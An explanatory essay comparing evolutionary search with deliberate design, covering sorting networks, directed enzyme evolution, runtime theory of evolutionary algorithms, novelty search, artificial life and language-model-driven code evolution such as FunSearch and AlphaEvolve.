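This is weak evidence that 180 is the minimum. All the searches started from the record and kept its first few layers fixed, so they would have missed any better network that begins differently. The agents had also set up the scoring backward, so the system would have ranked a network with 179 comparators below one with 180. Its automatic checks didn't catch the mistake.

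Sorting networks therefore give no support to the claim that evolution reaches designs beyond people in principle, but they do suggest that it can outdo hand design when time and computation are limited. For 18 to 29 inputs, evolution has found networks that people had not found by hand in decades, and exhaustive methods are far too slow at those sizes. These networks usually improve on the previous record by only a few percent or less.

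### Improving enzymes by selection

Enzymes are much harder to design than sorting networks, because nobody can predict an enzyme's behavior from a simple theorem. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. It is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long, that folds so that some of them surround a pocket called the active site, where the reaction happens. Since there are 20 standard amino acids, a chain of 300 has 5,700 possible single substitutions and about 16 million possible pairs of substitutions.

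Frances Arnold, a chemical engineer at Caltech, used directed evolution to improve enzymes rather than wait for a theory that could predict which changes would help. A researcher starts with an enzyme that already does the desired job a little. She copies its gene in a way that introduces random mistakes, puts the copies into bacteria so that each colony makes one variant, and measures how well each variant works. The gene of the best variant becomes the parent for the next round.

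In 1993 Arnold and her student Keqin Chen reported altering subtilisin, an enzyme that cuts up other proteins. It works in water but almost stops in a strong solution of the solvent dimethylformamide. After several rounds they had a variant with ten changed amino acids that was 256 times as active in the solvent as the original. Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this line of work.

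Directed evolution shares Thompson's advantage of testing candidates in the real world, but somebody has to make and measure every variant. It also needs a starting enzyme with at least a trace of the right activity, because there is no basis for selection if every variant scores zero.

Arnold's group evolved an enzyme that joins carbon to silicon. Both elements are very common, but biologists know of no living thing that makes this bond. In 2016 Jennifer Kan, Arnold and colleagues tried a small iron-containing protein from a bacterium found in Icelandic hot springs. The protein normally carries electrons, but when they supplied a silicon compound and a reactive carbon compound that cells don't normally contain, it joined the two, though not very well. The researchers then tried different amino acids at positions near the iron atom. With three changes, each protein molecule made more than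 15 times as much product over its working life as a molecule of the best synthetic catalysts for the reaction.

Trying all 19 alternatives at each of three positions, one position after another, takes only 57 different variants. Researchers usually test more, because they make the variants at random and get duplicates. The search was small because people had done so much before it began. Chemists already knew how to make carbon-silicon bonds with synthetic catalysts. Arnold's group knew that similar proteins could carry out related reactions, and it chose the protein, the ingredients and the positions to change.

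The carbon-silicon enzyme shows that selection in a laboratory can reach a function that natural selection apparently never did. It is weaker evidence that selection is better than deliberate design. Nobody could have designed the enzyme from scratch in 2016, but a chemist reasoned that such a protein might form carbon-silicon bonds, and the starting protein could already do so slightly.

### The Kemp elimination, designed and evolved

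Computational enzyme design is meant to supply the starting point that directed evolution lacks. David Baker, a biochemist at the University of Washington who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, led much of the early work. His group started with the reaction and calculated where a few chemical groups would have to sit to speed it up. A program then searched known protein structures for one whose backbone could hold those groups in place. Another program chose the surrounding amino acids so that the protein would still fold and its pocket would fit the reacting molecules.

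The last step itself includes a search, in which the program makes random substitutions and mostly keeps those that lower the protein's calculated energy. This resembles an evolutionary algorithm, except that the program repeatedly evaluates a single candidate in a computer model, and people make only the final few designs in the laboratory.

The standard test for these methods is the Kemp elimination, a reaction in which a base removes a hydrogen ion from a small molecule and one of the molecule's rings opens. The reaction has only one step and is easy to measure. No known natural enzyme evolved to catalyze it, so designers can't copy a natural solution.

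Chemists compare the results by catalytic efficiency. This is the maximum number of reactions one enzyme molecule can carry out per second, divided by the concentration of starting material at which it works at half that speed. A typical natural enzyme has an efficiency of around 100,000 M⁻¹s⁻¹. The values in the table are approximate.

| Year | Enzyme | How researchers made it | Efficiency (M⁻¹s⁻¹) |
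|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | KE59 | Computational design | 160 |
| 2008 | Improved KE07 | Design, then 7 rounds of directed evolution | 2,600 |
| 2012 | HG3 | Computational design | 430 |
| 2013 | HG3.17 | HG3, then 17 rounds of directed evolution | 230,000 |
| 2025 | Best initial result of Listov and colleagues | Computational design | 12,700 |
| 2025 | The same enzyme with one more designed change | Computational design | more than 100,000 |

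In 2008 Daniela Röthlisberger, Baker and colleagues tested 59 enzyme designs, and eight showed measurable activity. That was impressive for a reaction with no natural enzyme to copy, but even the best design was hundreds of times less efficient than a typical natural enzyme. The researchers then used directed evolution to improve one of the weaker designs, KE07, more than 200-fold. Directed evolution usually involves hundreds or thousands of variants in each round.

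Stephen Mayo's group at Caltech designed HG3 after an earlier design didn't work at all. They studied the failed design's structure, simulated its movements, and concluded that its active site was too exposed to water and too loose. Their revised designs worked. Yudkowsky counts learning from failure in this way among designers' advantages.

Donald Hilvert's group in Zurich then put HG3 through 17 rounds of directed evolution, which made it about 500 times as efficient. The evolved enzyme carries out about 700 reactions per second. Its structure showed that the starting molecule now fitted the pocket very closely. A new amino acid also helped stabilize the electric charge that builds up during the reaction. Both features made sense to chemists once they saw them, but the designers' models in 2012 weren't accurate enough to produce them.

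In 2013, then, the evidence favored having people design a poor enzyme and using selection to make it a good one. Dina Listov, Sarel Fleishman and colleagues changed this considerably with results published in *Nature* in 2025. They assembled new backbones from fragments of natural proteins that share a barrel-like shape, and used calculations both to stabilize the whole protein and to design the active site. Their first working designs were weak, but a second round of calculation suggested better combinations of amino acids in the active site. The best resulting enzyme had more than 140 differences from any natural protein, stayed folded above 85 °C and reached a catalytic efficiency of 12,700 M⁻¹s⁻¹.

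Earlier Kemp enzymes all had a flat, ring-shaped amino acid next to the starting molecule, and researchers thought it was essential. Listov's team then replaced it with a different kind of amino acid, and their enzyme's efficiency rose to more than 100,000. The evolved enzymes had kept the ring-shaped one, perhaps because they descended from designs that already had it.

The team tested dozens of proteins rather than thousands of random mutants. This was still trial and error, but each candidate drew on much more knowledge. For this reaction, the obstacle to designing efficient enzymes in 2008 turned out to be the models of the time, though it would have been reasonable then to think that such enzymes depended on details too subtle for people to calculate.

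The evolved enzyme HG3.17 is still about twice as efficient as the best 2025 design, and its top speed is more than 20 times higher, at 700 reactions per second compared with 30. Directed evolution could presumably improve the 2025 enzyme too. But researchers can now get a good Kemp enzyme quickly by calculation alone, which wasn't possible in 2013.

The Kemp elimination is also an unusually simple reaction, so success with it might not carry over to others. Another result from 2025 is encouraging because it involved a reaction with several steps. Baker's group used neural networks to design enzymes that split molecules called esters, and reached efficiencies of up to about 220,000. However, the test molecules split fairly easily. For many difficult reactions, directed evolution is probably still safer if you have a starting enzyme and a fast way to measure the variants.

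The better models also depend heavily on evolution. Listov's team used pieces of natural proteins, and Baker's group used neural networks trained on natural protein structures that biologists had collected over decades. These results show that people can now design some efficient enzymes without evolving them in the laboratory, but not that people could have done so without billions of years of natural selection to learn from.

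## How much trial and error costs, and where it stalls

Whether an evolutionary search is expensive depends on what it has to find. Mathematicians have worked out the cost precisely for a few artificial problems, using an algorithm even simpler than Mitchell's example with eight digits. It has one parent and one offspring, like Rechenberg's early method, and researchers call it the (1+1) EA. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) gives the steps:

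1. Write down a random string of n binary digits.
2. Copy it, flipping each digit with probability 1/n, so that one digit flips on average.
3. Keep the copy if it scores at least as well as the original, and otherwise discard it.
4. Go back to step 2.

### Counting ones

Suppose the score is the number of 1s, and s digits are still 0. The chance that one particular 0 flips while the other n − 1 digits stay the same is

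(1/n) × (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹

The second factor is never below 1/e, or about 0.37. Any of the s zeros will do, so each trial succeeds with a probability of at least s/(en), and the average wait for an improvement is at most en/s trials. Even if the string starts with nothing but 0s, the waits add up to at most

en × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

The sum in brackets is roughly ln n, the natural logarithm of n, so the search takes about e × n × ln n trials.

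For 100 digits, that is 2.718 × 100 × 4.605, or about 1,250 trials. With 50 zeros left, an improvement takes about five trials, but fixing the last zero takes about 270. The estimate is a bit high because a random string already has about fifty 1s and a lucky copy can fix two digits at once. *General Drift Analysis with Tail Bounds* (2013) proves that the average lies between en ln n − 7.82n and en ln n − 0.14n, apart from smaller terms. For 100 digits, that is roughly 470 to 1,240 trials.

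There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 binary digits, so finding the right one in 1,250 trials is far better than guessing. But a person who knew only that the score counts matches with a hidden string could find it in about 100 trials, by flipping one digit at a time and noting whether the score rises or falls.

Tuning the mutation rate doesn't help the algorithm much. *Tight Bounds on the Optimization Time of the (1+1) EA* (2011) shows that if each digit flips with probability c/n, the search takes (eᶜ/c) × n ln n trials. This number is smallest when c is 1, and doubling the mutation rate from there adds about 36 percent. The same formula holds if some digits are worth more points than others.

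A larger population doesn't help much either, as long as the algorithm uses only mutation. *A New Method for Lower Bounds on the Running Time* (2011) proves that every such algorithm with the usual mutation rate needs at least en ln n − en ln ln n − 3en trials on this problem. For 100 digits the bound is about 21 trials, too low to be useful, but for a million digits it is nearly 60 percent of en ln n.

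### A valley four digits wide

Counting ones is easy because every correct change earns a point. A standard harder problem, the jump function, has a fitness valley just before the best string. With 100 digits and a jump of four, the score rises with the number of ones up to 96. Strings with 97, 98 or 99 ones score lower than all others, and the string with 100 ones scores highest.

The algorithm climbs to 96 fairly quickly and then gets stuck. Fixing one, two or three of the remaining zeros lowers the score, so it has to flip all four in a single copy and leave the other 96 digits alone. *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy* (2021) gives the chance of this for a jump of k digits:

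(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × n⁻ᵏ

For n = 100 and k = 4, this probability is 0.381 × 10⁻⁸, so the average wait is about 262 million trials. The rule of thumb e × nᵏ gives nearly the same number, 272 million. Each extra digit makes the wait almost 100 times longer.

How long this takes depends on the evaluator's speed. The table converts the waits from trials into time at two speeds from earlier cases: five seconds a trial for Thompson's chip, and 1.2 million trials a second for the program that Ganesan's agents used on sorting networks.

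| Digits that must change together | Average trials | At 5 seconds a trial | At 1.2 million trials a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 23 minutes | under a millisecond |
| 2 | 26,800 | 1.5 days | 0.02 seconds |
| 3 | 2.65 million | 5 months | 2 seconds |
| 4 | 262 million | 42 years | under 4 minutes |
| 5 | 26 billion | 4,100 years | 6 hours |

So a fast evaluator makes short valleys passable, but even a very fast one gains only a few digits.

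The valley hardly slows a person who knows that the score depends only on the number of matches. She starts from a random string with about 50 matches, where flipping a digit still raises or lowers the score in the ordinary way. After about 100 trials she knows every digit of the best string and can write it down without testing a string in the valley. She changes about 50 digits at once and none of the strings in between has to work, which is the advantage that Yudkowsky and Drexler claim for designers.

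One way for an evolutionary algorithm to shorten the wait is to allow bigger changes. A search that flips exactly one digit at a time can never cross the valley, as *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020) points out. If the algorithm flips four digits per copy on average, the wait for a jump of four falls from 262 million trials to about 20 million. But a population with mutation alone still needs at least about nᵏ trials at the usual rate, according to *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima* (2020), and higher rates don't change how the number of trials grows with n.

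Crossover can do much better. Two parents with 96 ones each, and their zeros in different places, differ in eight digits. If the program picks each of these digits at random from one parent or the other, the offspring gets all eight ones with a probability of 1 in 2⁸, or 1 in 256. Such parents are hard to get, because members of a population are usually close relatives and tend to have their zeros in the same places. *An Exponential Lower Bound for the Runtime of the cGA* (2019) cites a proof that, with extra rules to keep the population diverse, the number of trials can fall to the order of n log n + 4ᵏ. Here k is 4, so the second term is the 256 calculated above.

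Another approach, the compact genetic algorithm, keeps no parents. Instead, it stores a probability of setting each digit to 1. It generates two strings from these probabilities, compares their scores, and shifts the probabilities toward the winner. *A Tight Runtime Analysis for the cGA on Jump Functions* (2019) shows that it can cross sufficiently short valleys without extra trials, because it can generate the best string directly once most of the probabilities are high. It still works by trial and error, but it builds a crude model of what good strings look like.

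### No free lunch

No method works well on every problem. In the needle-in-a-haystack problem, one string scores 1 and all the others score 0. A failed trial rules out only the string tried, so neither evolution nor a clever engineer can do better than checking the strings one by one in any order.

David Wolpert and William Macready proved a much more general result in 1997, known as the no-free-lunch theorem. It applies to problems with a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. Any two search methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well on average across all possible ways of assigning scores to candidates.

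A small example with three candidates, each scoring 0 or 1, shows why. There are eight possible assignments of scores. If a method tests the first candidate and it scores 1, four assignments remain. Each of the other two candidates scores 1 in two of those four, so the first result doesn't help the method choose which to test next. The same holds for any number of candidates.

The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't prove that evolutionary algorithms are no better than random guessing at engineering problems, though people sometimes cite it as proof. It averages over all possible assignments of scores to designs, and engineers' problems aren't a fair sample of these. In almost all assignments the scores are pure noise, so a turbine blade slightly thicker than a good one is no more likely to be good than a design picked at random. In the real world, similar designs usually perform similarly. The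 theorem also counts only trials, so it can't be used to compare how much computation different methods need to produce the next candidate.

A method can therefore beat random search only if it suits the problem. This applies to deliberate design too, since an engineer's theory helps her only with problems it fits.

### The Royal Road

Holland expected genetic algorithms to suit problems whose solutions can be built from short pieces. According to his building-block hypothesis, the algorithms find good pieces in different candidates and combine them by crossover. *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* (Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, 1994) tested this on a Royal Road function, a problem designed to favor genetic algorithms.

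Each candidate had 64 digits in eight blocks of eight. A block earned 8 points if all its digits were 1 and nothing otherwise, so the best string scored 64. The researchers ran a genetic algorithm 200 times, along with three kinds of hill climbing, which change one digit at a time. Mitchell and Forrest, in *Fitness Landscapes*, describe the differences between them:

- Steepest-ascent hill climbing tests all 64 possible flips and takes the best one. If none raises the score, it starts again from a new random string.
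- Next-ascent hill climbing takes the first flip that raises the score, and also starts again when it finds none.
- Random-mutation hill climbing flips a randomly chosen digit and keeps the change if the score rises or stays the same.

The genetic algorithm needed 61,334 trials on average. The first two hill climbers never found the best string within 256,000 trials, as the researchers had expected. But random-mutation hill climbing needed only 6,179, about a tenth as many as the genetic algorithm.

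The hill climbers performed so differently because only one of them accepted changes that left the score equal. If five digits of a block are right, fixing a sixth doesn't raise the score, so the two strict methods don't make the change. The third wanders among strings with equal scores until it happens to complete a block. Completing one block takes it 301 trials on average. The remaining blocks take longer, because more and more of its flips fall on blocks that are already finished. Mitchell and colleagues calculated that all eight would take 301 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or about 6,550 trials, which is close to what they measured.

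The genetic algorithm suffered from a problem called hitchhiking. When a string completed a block, its descendants soon took over the population and brought along any 0s the string had elsewhere. Crossover then had few strings that could supply the other blocks.

They analyzed an idealized genetic algorithm to see how well crossover could do at best. It generates random strings and saves each completed block as it appears. Finding all the blocks takes about 256 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or roughly 700 trials. That is almost nine times faster than the hill climber, but the algorithm must be given the blocks in advance, and that information is already enough to write down the answer.

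The researchers then changed the problem to reduce hitchhiking, using 128 digits and smaller rewards for each success. In these preliminary runs the genetic algorithm reached the middle levels much faster than hill climbing, and it reached the third of four levels about twice as often. Neither method ever reached the fourth level within a million trials.

The Royal Road result is strong evidence against the idea that crossover automatically assembles good parts. But the winning hill climber also makes blind changes and keeps the ones that do no harm, which is nearly the same as the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, so the result doesn't favor deliberate design over evolution. Engineers should therefore try the simplest form of selection first, and use a population only if it does better.

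### How fast selection can store information

In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends a limit he first proposed in 1995 on how much information a species can gain from selection in one generation. If each pair of parents has N offspring and the population stays the same size, two of the N survive to breed. Choosing two out of four provides one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, and choosing two out of sixteen provides three. The limit is about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, whether or not the species reproduces sexually.

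Worden counts only information that affects bodies or behavior. For example, a species split equally between blue-eyed and brown-eyed members gains one bit when all its members come to have blue eyes.

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different conclusion in 1999. In his model a genome has G digits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones, as in the counting-ones game. Every generation the population doubles and the fitter half survives. With mutation alone, the population gains at most about one bit a generation. With recombination, where offspring mix their parents' genes, it can gain on the order of √G bits.

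The square root comes from the variation among genomes. A random genome of 10,000 digits has about 5,000 good digits, with a standard deviation of 50, which is half the square root of 10,000. Keeping the better half of the population raises the average by about 40 good digits. Without sex, the survivors' offspring are nearly copies of them, so selection soon has little variation left to act on. Mixing the survivors' genes doesn't raise the average, but it restores much of the variation, so the next generation can improve by a similar amount.

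Worden objects that fitness doesn't simply add up, as MacKay's model assumes. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if a single enzyme is missing, however good the others are. Worden admits that his own proof isn't rigorous. He is right that MacKay chose an unusually easy problem, but he goes too far in calling the model irrelevant to every living species. Many traits, such as height, depend on thousands of genes whose small effects roughly add up.

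Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit that helps explain the disagreement. The information a population gains in a generation is at most

k × N × C

Here N is the size of the population (in Worden's formula it is the number of offspring), and C is the variation in fitness within the population, measured in bits. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. This limit can be N times higher than the early ones, but a population gets near it only when selection on each gene is weak. Strong selection mostly makes a gene spread faster, which adds nothing to the final result, and in the extreme case the gain drops back to C bits.

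With a population of 10,000 and a modest C of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits a generation. At that rate, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions would have undone some of the gains. Their result refutes the claim that one bit a generation is a universal ceiling, but it doesn't show that natural populations gain information much faster.

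The dispute affects how much evolution could have added to the human brain. Worden's limit for the brain is less than one bit a generation. Over two million years, or very roughly 100,000 generations, that adds up to under 100,000 bits, about as much as a few pages of text. He concludes that our brains contain very little new design beyond what other mammals already had. This may be true, but it no longer follows from the speed limit alone. Yudkowsky relied on a similar limit in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, then added a note that a simulation of a sexually reproducing population didn't match his result.

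For an engineer, N is the number of candidates she scores. If her program keeps the better half, C is one bit, so the limit is one or two bits per trial regardless of population size. The (1+1) EA falls well short of this limit on the counting-ones problem, where it takes about 1,250 trials to set 100 digits.

### Rewards along the way

The valley calculations suggest that selection should fail when a useful result needs many coordinated parts and partial versions earn no reward. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested this in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) using Avida, software in which small self-copying programs mutate and compete for computing time.

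The ancestor had 50 instructions and could copy itself but could not perform any logic functions. A program that evolved one of nine logic functions ran faster from then on, by a factor of 2 for the easiest functions and 32 for the hardest. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings of 32 binary digits and marks every place where they agree. The only logical operation available was NAND (which gives 0 only if both inputs are 1). EQU needs at least five NAND operations, plus other instructions to move data between them. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

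The EQU function evolved in 23 of 50 populations that were also rewarded for simpler functions. It never evolved in another 50 populations that were rewarded only for EQU, although these tried more different programs on average. Each population tried only tens of millions of the about 10⁷¹ possible programs of 50 instructions, so without rewards for simpler functions, the search had little chance of finding EQU.

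No particular simpler function was necessary for EQU to evolve. The researchers also tried all 36 ways of removing the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions, with ten populations each. EQU evolved in at least one of the ten populations every time, and in 124 of the 360 populations overall, or 34 percent, compared with 46 percent in the original experiment.

In one population, the researchers traced all 111 mutational steps from the ancestor to the first program that performed EQU. Forty-five steps were improvements, 48 made no difference, and 18 were harmful. The second-to-last step destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs had this mutation, and one of their offspring gained EQU with one more change. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, the program could no longer perform EQU. Three of the 23 successful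 populations depended on a harmful mutation just before EQU appeared, so a population can sometimes cross a short valley by luck, as the theory predicts.

The researchers chose the nine functions and set the rewards to rise with difficulty, so a critic could say they supplied the intermediate steps themselves. But they didn't specify a route, and the 23 populations took between 51 and 721 steps along very different ones. The experiment is strong evidence that selection can build something complicated when useful intermediate steps are plentiful. Often nobody knows whether a given engineering problem has such steps until someone has solved it.

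### Searching for novelty

Rewarding closeness to the goal can hinder a search when nobody knows the intermediate steps. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley showed this by evolving small neural networks to control simulated robots in mazes, where each robot had a limited time to reach the exit. The usual evaluator scored a robot by how close to the exit it finished. In their harder maze, a dead end came very near the exit, while the route to the exit first led away from it.

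Their alternative, novelty search, scored each robot by how far its finishing point lay from those of the most similar robots, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones. The exit's location did not affect the score. A robot that crashed somewhere new scored higher than one that crashed where many others had.

A 2011 article reports 40 runs of each method on the harder maze. Novelty search found a robot that reached the exit in 39 runs, and the goal-directed search did so in 3. A control that chose parents at random succeeded about as rarely as the goal-directed search.

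The maze shows clearly that an evaluator can steer a search into a trap, but it also suits novelty search particularly well. Lehman and Stanley described a robot's behavior by the two coordinates of its finishing point. Walls enclosed the maze, so robots had a limited number of new places to finish, and one of them was the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened a gap in the outer wall, robots could be novel by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search lost most of its advantage. An antenna can also be new in endlessly many useless ways, so someone using novelty search to design one would have to decide which differences count as new.

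Later methods usually combine the two ideas by keeping the best candidate of each of many kinds. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Can computers develop human-like intelligence by imitating our own evolutionary path?* mentions a system from 2019 that used such stepping stones to master two video games that popular learning methods had failed to master. That system, Go-Explore, saved the situations it had reached, returned to promising ones, and explored from there. It also used the game's score, and its first version could restart the game from any saved point, which a real robot can't do.

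### Pictures that nobody was aiming for

Stanley's broader argument against objectives comes from Picbreeder, a website his group launched in 2007. Visitors saw a set of abstract pictures drawn by small neural networks, clicked on the ones they liked, and got a new set of mutated offspring. They could publish the results for other visitors to develop further. Over time people bred recognizable pictures of skulls, butterflies and cars. Stanley bred a car from a picture of an alien face when the eyes turned into wheels.

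Nobody looking for a picture of a car would have thought a picture of an alien face was worth keeping. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman argue that the stepping stones to an ambitious goal usually don't resemble it, so an evaluator that measures resemblance throws them away. Stanley and Lehman recommend collecting whatever seems interesting and accepting that it may lead somewhere unexpected.

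Brian Woolley and Stanley tested the claim in 2011 by using pictures that Picbreeder's visitors had bred as targets for an automatic search. The program used the same kind of networks and scored candidates by how closely they matched the target. It usually failed to reproduce the complicated pictures, even after many thousands of generations, far more than the visitors had needed.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to search with objectives, because its targets were pictures that Picbreeder's visitors had already found, out of a huge number they could have found. Visitors asked in advance for one particular skull would almost certainly have failed too. Picbreeder is also weak evidence about what evolution can do without people, because people did the selecting, and noticing that a blob looks a bit like a face takes a great deal of knowledge.

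In 2025, Akarsh Kumar, Stanley and two colleagues showed that the failure also depended on the search method. They trained a network by gradient descent with Picbreeder's skull as the target, and it drew the skull almost perfectly. But the trained network was organized differently from the bred one. Changing one number in the bred network could open the skull's mouth or close an eye, while changes to the trained network mostly distorted the picture in meaningless ways. They suspect that networks organized like the bred one would be easier to improve further, but they studied only a few small networks that each draw a single picture, which can't establish this for larger systems.

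Engineers often have to meet a fixed objective. NASA, for example, needed an antenna that met its requirements, and an interesting antenna suited to some other satellite would not have helped. The argument against objectives applies best to long-term research, where nobody yet knows what useful intermediate results look like.

### Simulated worlds since Tierra

Natural evolution has no fixed objective beyond survival and reproduction, and it has kept producing new kinds of organisms for billions of years. Researchers in artificial life have tried to reproduce this since Tom Ray's Tierra, a simulation from around 1990 in which his 80-byte program evolved into much shorter ones. Early on, parasites appeared that used their neighbors' copying instructions instead of carrying their own, then hosts that resisted them, then programs that exploited the parasites. After that, the changes became smaller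 and the programs showed no sustained growth in complexity.

Later simulations mostly followed the same pattern. In 1998 Mark Bedau and colleagues compared several of them with the fossil record, measuring how many new adaptations appeared and persisted over time. Those numbers kept growing in the fossil record but not in the simulations. Alastair Channon's Geb, a world of simulated creatures controlled by neural networks, later passed a version of this test. Researchers still disagree about whether such statistics measure what is interesting about evolution, since a simulation can keep producing new variants that no one finds impressive.

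A simulated world can run out of new abilities to reward. In the Avida population that the researchers traced, programs eventually performed all nine rewarded functions, and no other logic function could earn them more computing time. In nature, organisms create new opportunities for each other, as grass does for grazing animals and grazing animals do for wolves. A system called POET, published in 2019, imitates this by evolving obstacle courses together with the simulated walkers that cross them. Some walkers trained on other courses first and then learned ones that the same learning method couldn't master directly. But the variety of courses was limited because the designers had supplied only gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground. An improved version in 2020 could produce more varied landscapes, though still only landscapes to walk across.

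Stanley doubts that slow computers are the whole problem. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 137*, he says that computers are getting close to running as many generations as it took to evolve the human brain. He doesn't think today's algorithms would produce a brain even with that many generations, and concludes that people are missing something about how evolution works. However, the number of generations is a poor measure of the computation needed, because nature tested enormous numbers of organisms in each one, in a far richer world than any simulation.

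In 2024 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues mixed short random programs in a shared pool and let them overwrite each other. Self-copying programs often appeared on their own, whereas Ray had written Tierra's first self-copying program himself. This helps explain how evolution could start, but much less how it keeps going.

In work published in 2025, Kumar and colleagues used image-recognition networks to search automatically for interesting simulations. One search looked for simple grid worlds whose pictures kept changing in ways that were new by the network's measure, and it found some that stay varied for a long time. But that measure came from training on human images and descriptions, and a world that scores as new may not contain anything that is becoming more complex.

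In January 2026 Kumar and others reported an experiment with Core War, a game in which programs compete for control of a simulated computer's memory. The game had helped inspire Tierra. A language model wrote each new program to defeat all the earlier ones. Over many rounds the programs got better at beating human-written opponents they had never faced, so the arms race produced general skill. Programs from separate runs also came to behave more alike. An engineer might welcome that as a sign of a good strategy, but an open-ended simulation should keep finding different strategies.

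## When a language model proposes the variations

In the Core War experiment, each new program came from a language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text and computer code. A random change to a program usually breaks it, for instance by deleting a bracket or naming a variable that doesn't exist. When a language model makes the change, the program usually still runs, and the change is often one a programmer might try. Researchers call this kind of evolutionary loop "code evolution."

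Most present systems descend from FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Google DeepMind (2025) describes it as the first demonstration that functions written by a language model could help discover provably correct knowledge on an open scientific problem. One of its tasks was to find large cap sets, which are sets of grid points with no three in a line. For a grid with eight dimensions and three positions along each, the largest known cap set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

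FunSearch could change only a single function of 10 to 20 lines, and it needed millions of samples from a small model. For a related construction, Smith (2026) gives figures of two million programs and $800 to $1,400 in computing costs in *The Little Scientist*. AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor from May 2025, can change hundreds of lines at once and typically needs only thousands of samples, because it uses much better models and gives them more information.

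### One round of code evolution

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with these steps:

1. The system picks a parent from its archive of earlier programs, along with a few other programs as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's instructions.
3. A language model replies with edits. Each edit gives a passage of the parent to find and the text that should replace it.
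4. The system applies the edits to make a child program.
5. The evaluator runs the child and scores it, usually starting with easy tests so that bad programs fail cheaply.
6. The child goes into the archive with its score and can become a parent later.

If the system always chose the highest-scoring parent, the archive would soon fill with near copies of one program. To prevent this, AlphaEvolve keeps several separate populations and saves good programs of different kinds. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to calculations on encrypted data, mentions program length and complexity as features that distinguish these kinds.

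The evolved program doesn't have to be the answer itself. Someone who wants a good arrangement of points can evolve a program that builds the arrangement, or one that searches for it within a time limit. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* mostly uses the second approach. Asking a language model for a program takes far more computation than testing one arrangement, but the program can test millions of arrangements by itself. The slow search for programs draws on the model's extensive knowledge, while the fast search that each program runs may be as simple as hill climbing.

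### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers, with 48 multiplications. It works for complex numbers. The school method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as four 2 × 2 blocks, so using his method on the blocks and again inside them takes 7 × 7, or 49.

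The saving is only 2 percent, but repeatedly splitting a large matrix into blocks compounds it. A matrix with 1,024 rows allows five rounds of splitting into fours, and (48/49)⁵ is about 0.90, so the new method needs about 10 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's. That may not make real software faster, since additions and moving data also take time.

Finding such a method means choosing 2,304 numbers, 48 for each of the 48 multiplications, that satisfy 4,096 equations exactly. Novikov and colleagues started AlphaEvolve with an ordinary gradient-descent program for this problem. Over 15 successive changes, the language models added random noise, altered the starting values, and introduced a penalty that pushed the numbers towards whole and half values. The improved program found the method with 48 multiplications.

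Machine-learning researchers already use these techniques. The method itself was new, but it came from gradient descent, run by a program that selection had improved through edits that drew on existing human knowledge. Crediting only gradient descent, selection or human knowledge would be misleading.

AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 of the 16 combinations of matrix sizes that the white paper highlights, and matched it for the other two. For example, it lowered the record for multiplying a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 7 one from 66 multiplications to 63. For some sizes the researchers got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting program.

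The claim of a first improvement in 56 years also needs a qualification, which Novikov and colleagues give in a footnote. Mathematicians already knew methods with fewer than 49 multiplications, but they don't work on blocks, so they can't be used repeatedly on larger matrices. About a month after the announcement, Jean-Guillaume Dumas and two colleagues published a method with 48 multiplications that doesn't need complex numbers.

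AlphaEvolve also worked on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75 percent of them and improved on it in about 20 percent. In one problem, about how many different sums and differences sets of whole numbers can have, it raised a constant from 1.1446 to 1.1584 with a set of about 54,000 numbers. Later the same month, Robert Gerbicz raised it to about 1.173 with an explicit construction. His set has more than 10⁴³⁵⁴⁶ members, too many for any evaluator to go through one by one, so he had to reason about its structure.

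*CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source code-evolution system, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve on five of nine benchmarks. The comparison uses AlphaEvolve's published results, so it doesn't control for the budget or the model.

### Gains inside Google

AlphaEvolve's engineering results are all Google's own measurements. The simplest is a rule for assigning computing jobs to machines in its data centers. A machine that runs out of memory while its processors are half idle can't accept more work, so the idle capacity goes to waste. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The evolved rule gives the machine a score of

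−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the scheduler prefers the highest score. If a job would use half of both, the score is −3. If it would use 90 percent of the free processor capacity but 10 percent of the free memory, the score is about −10.1. The rule therefore favors machines where the job uses up both resources evenly. According to Google it recovers 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity on average.

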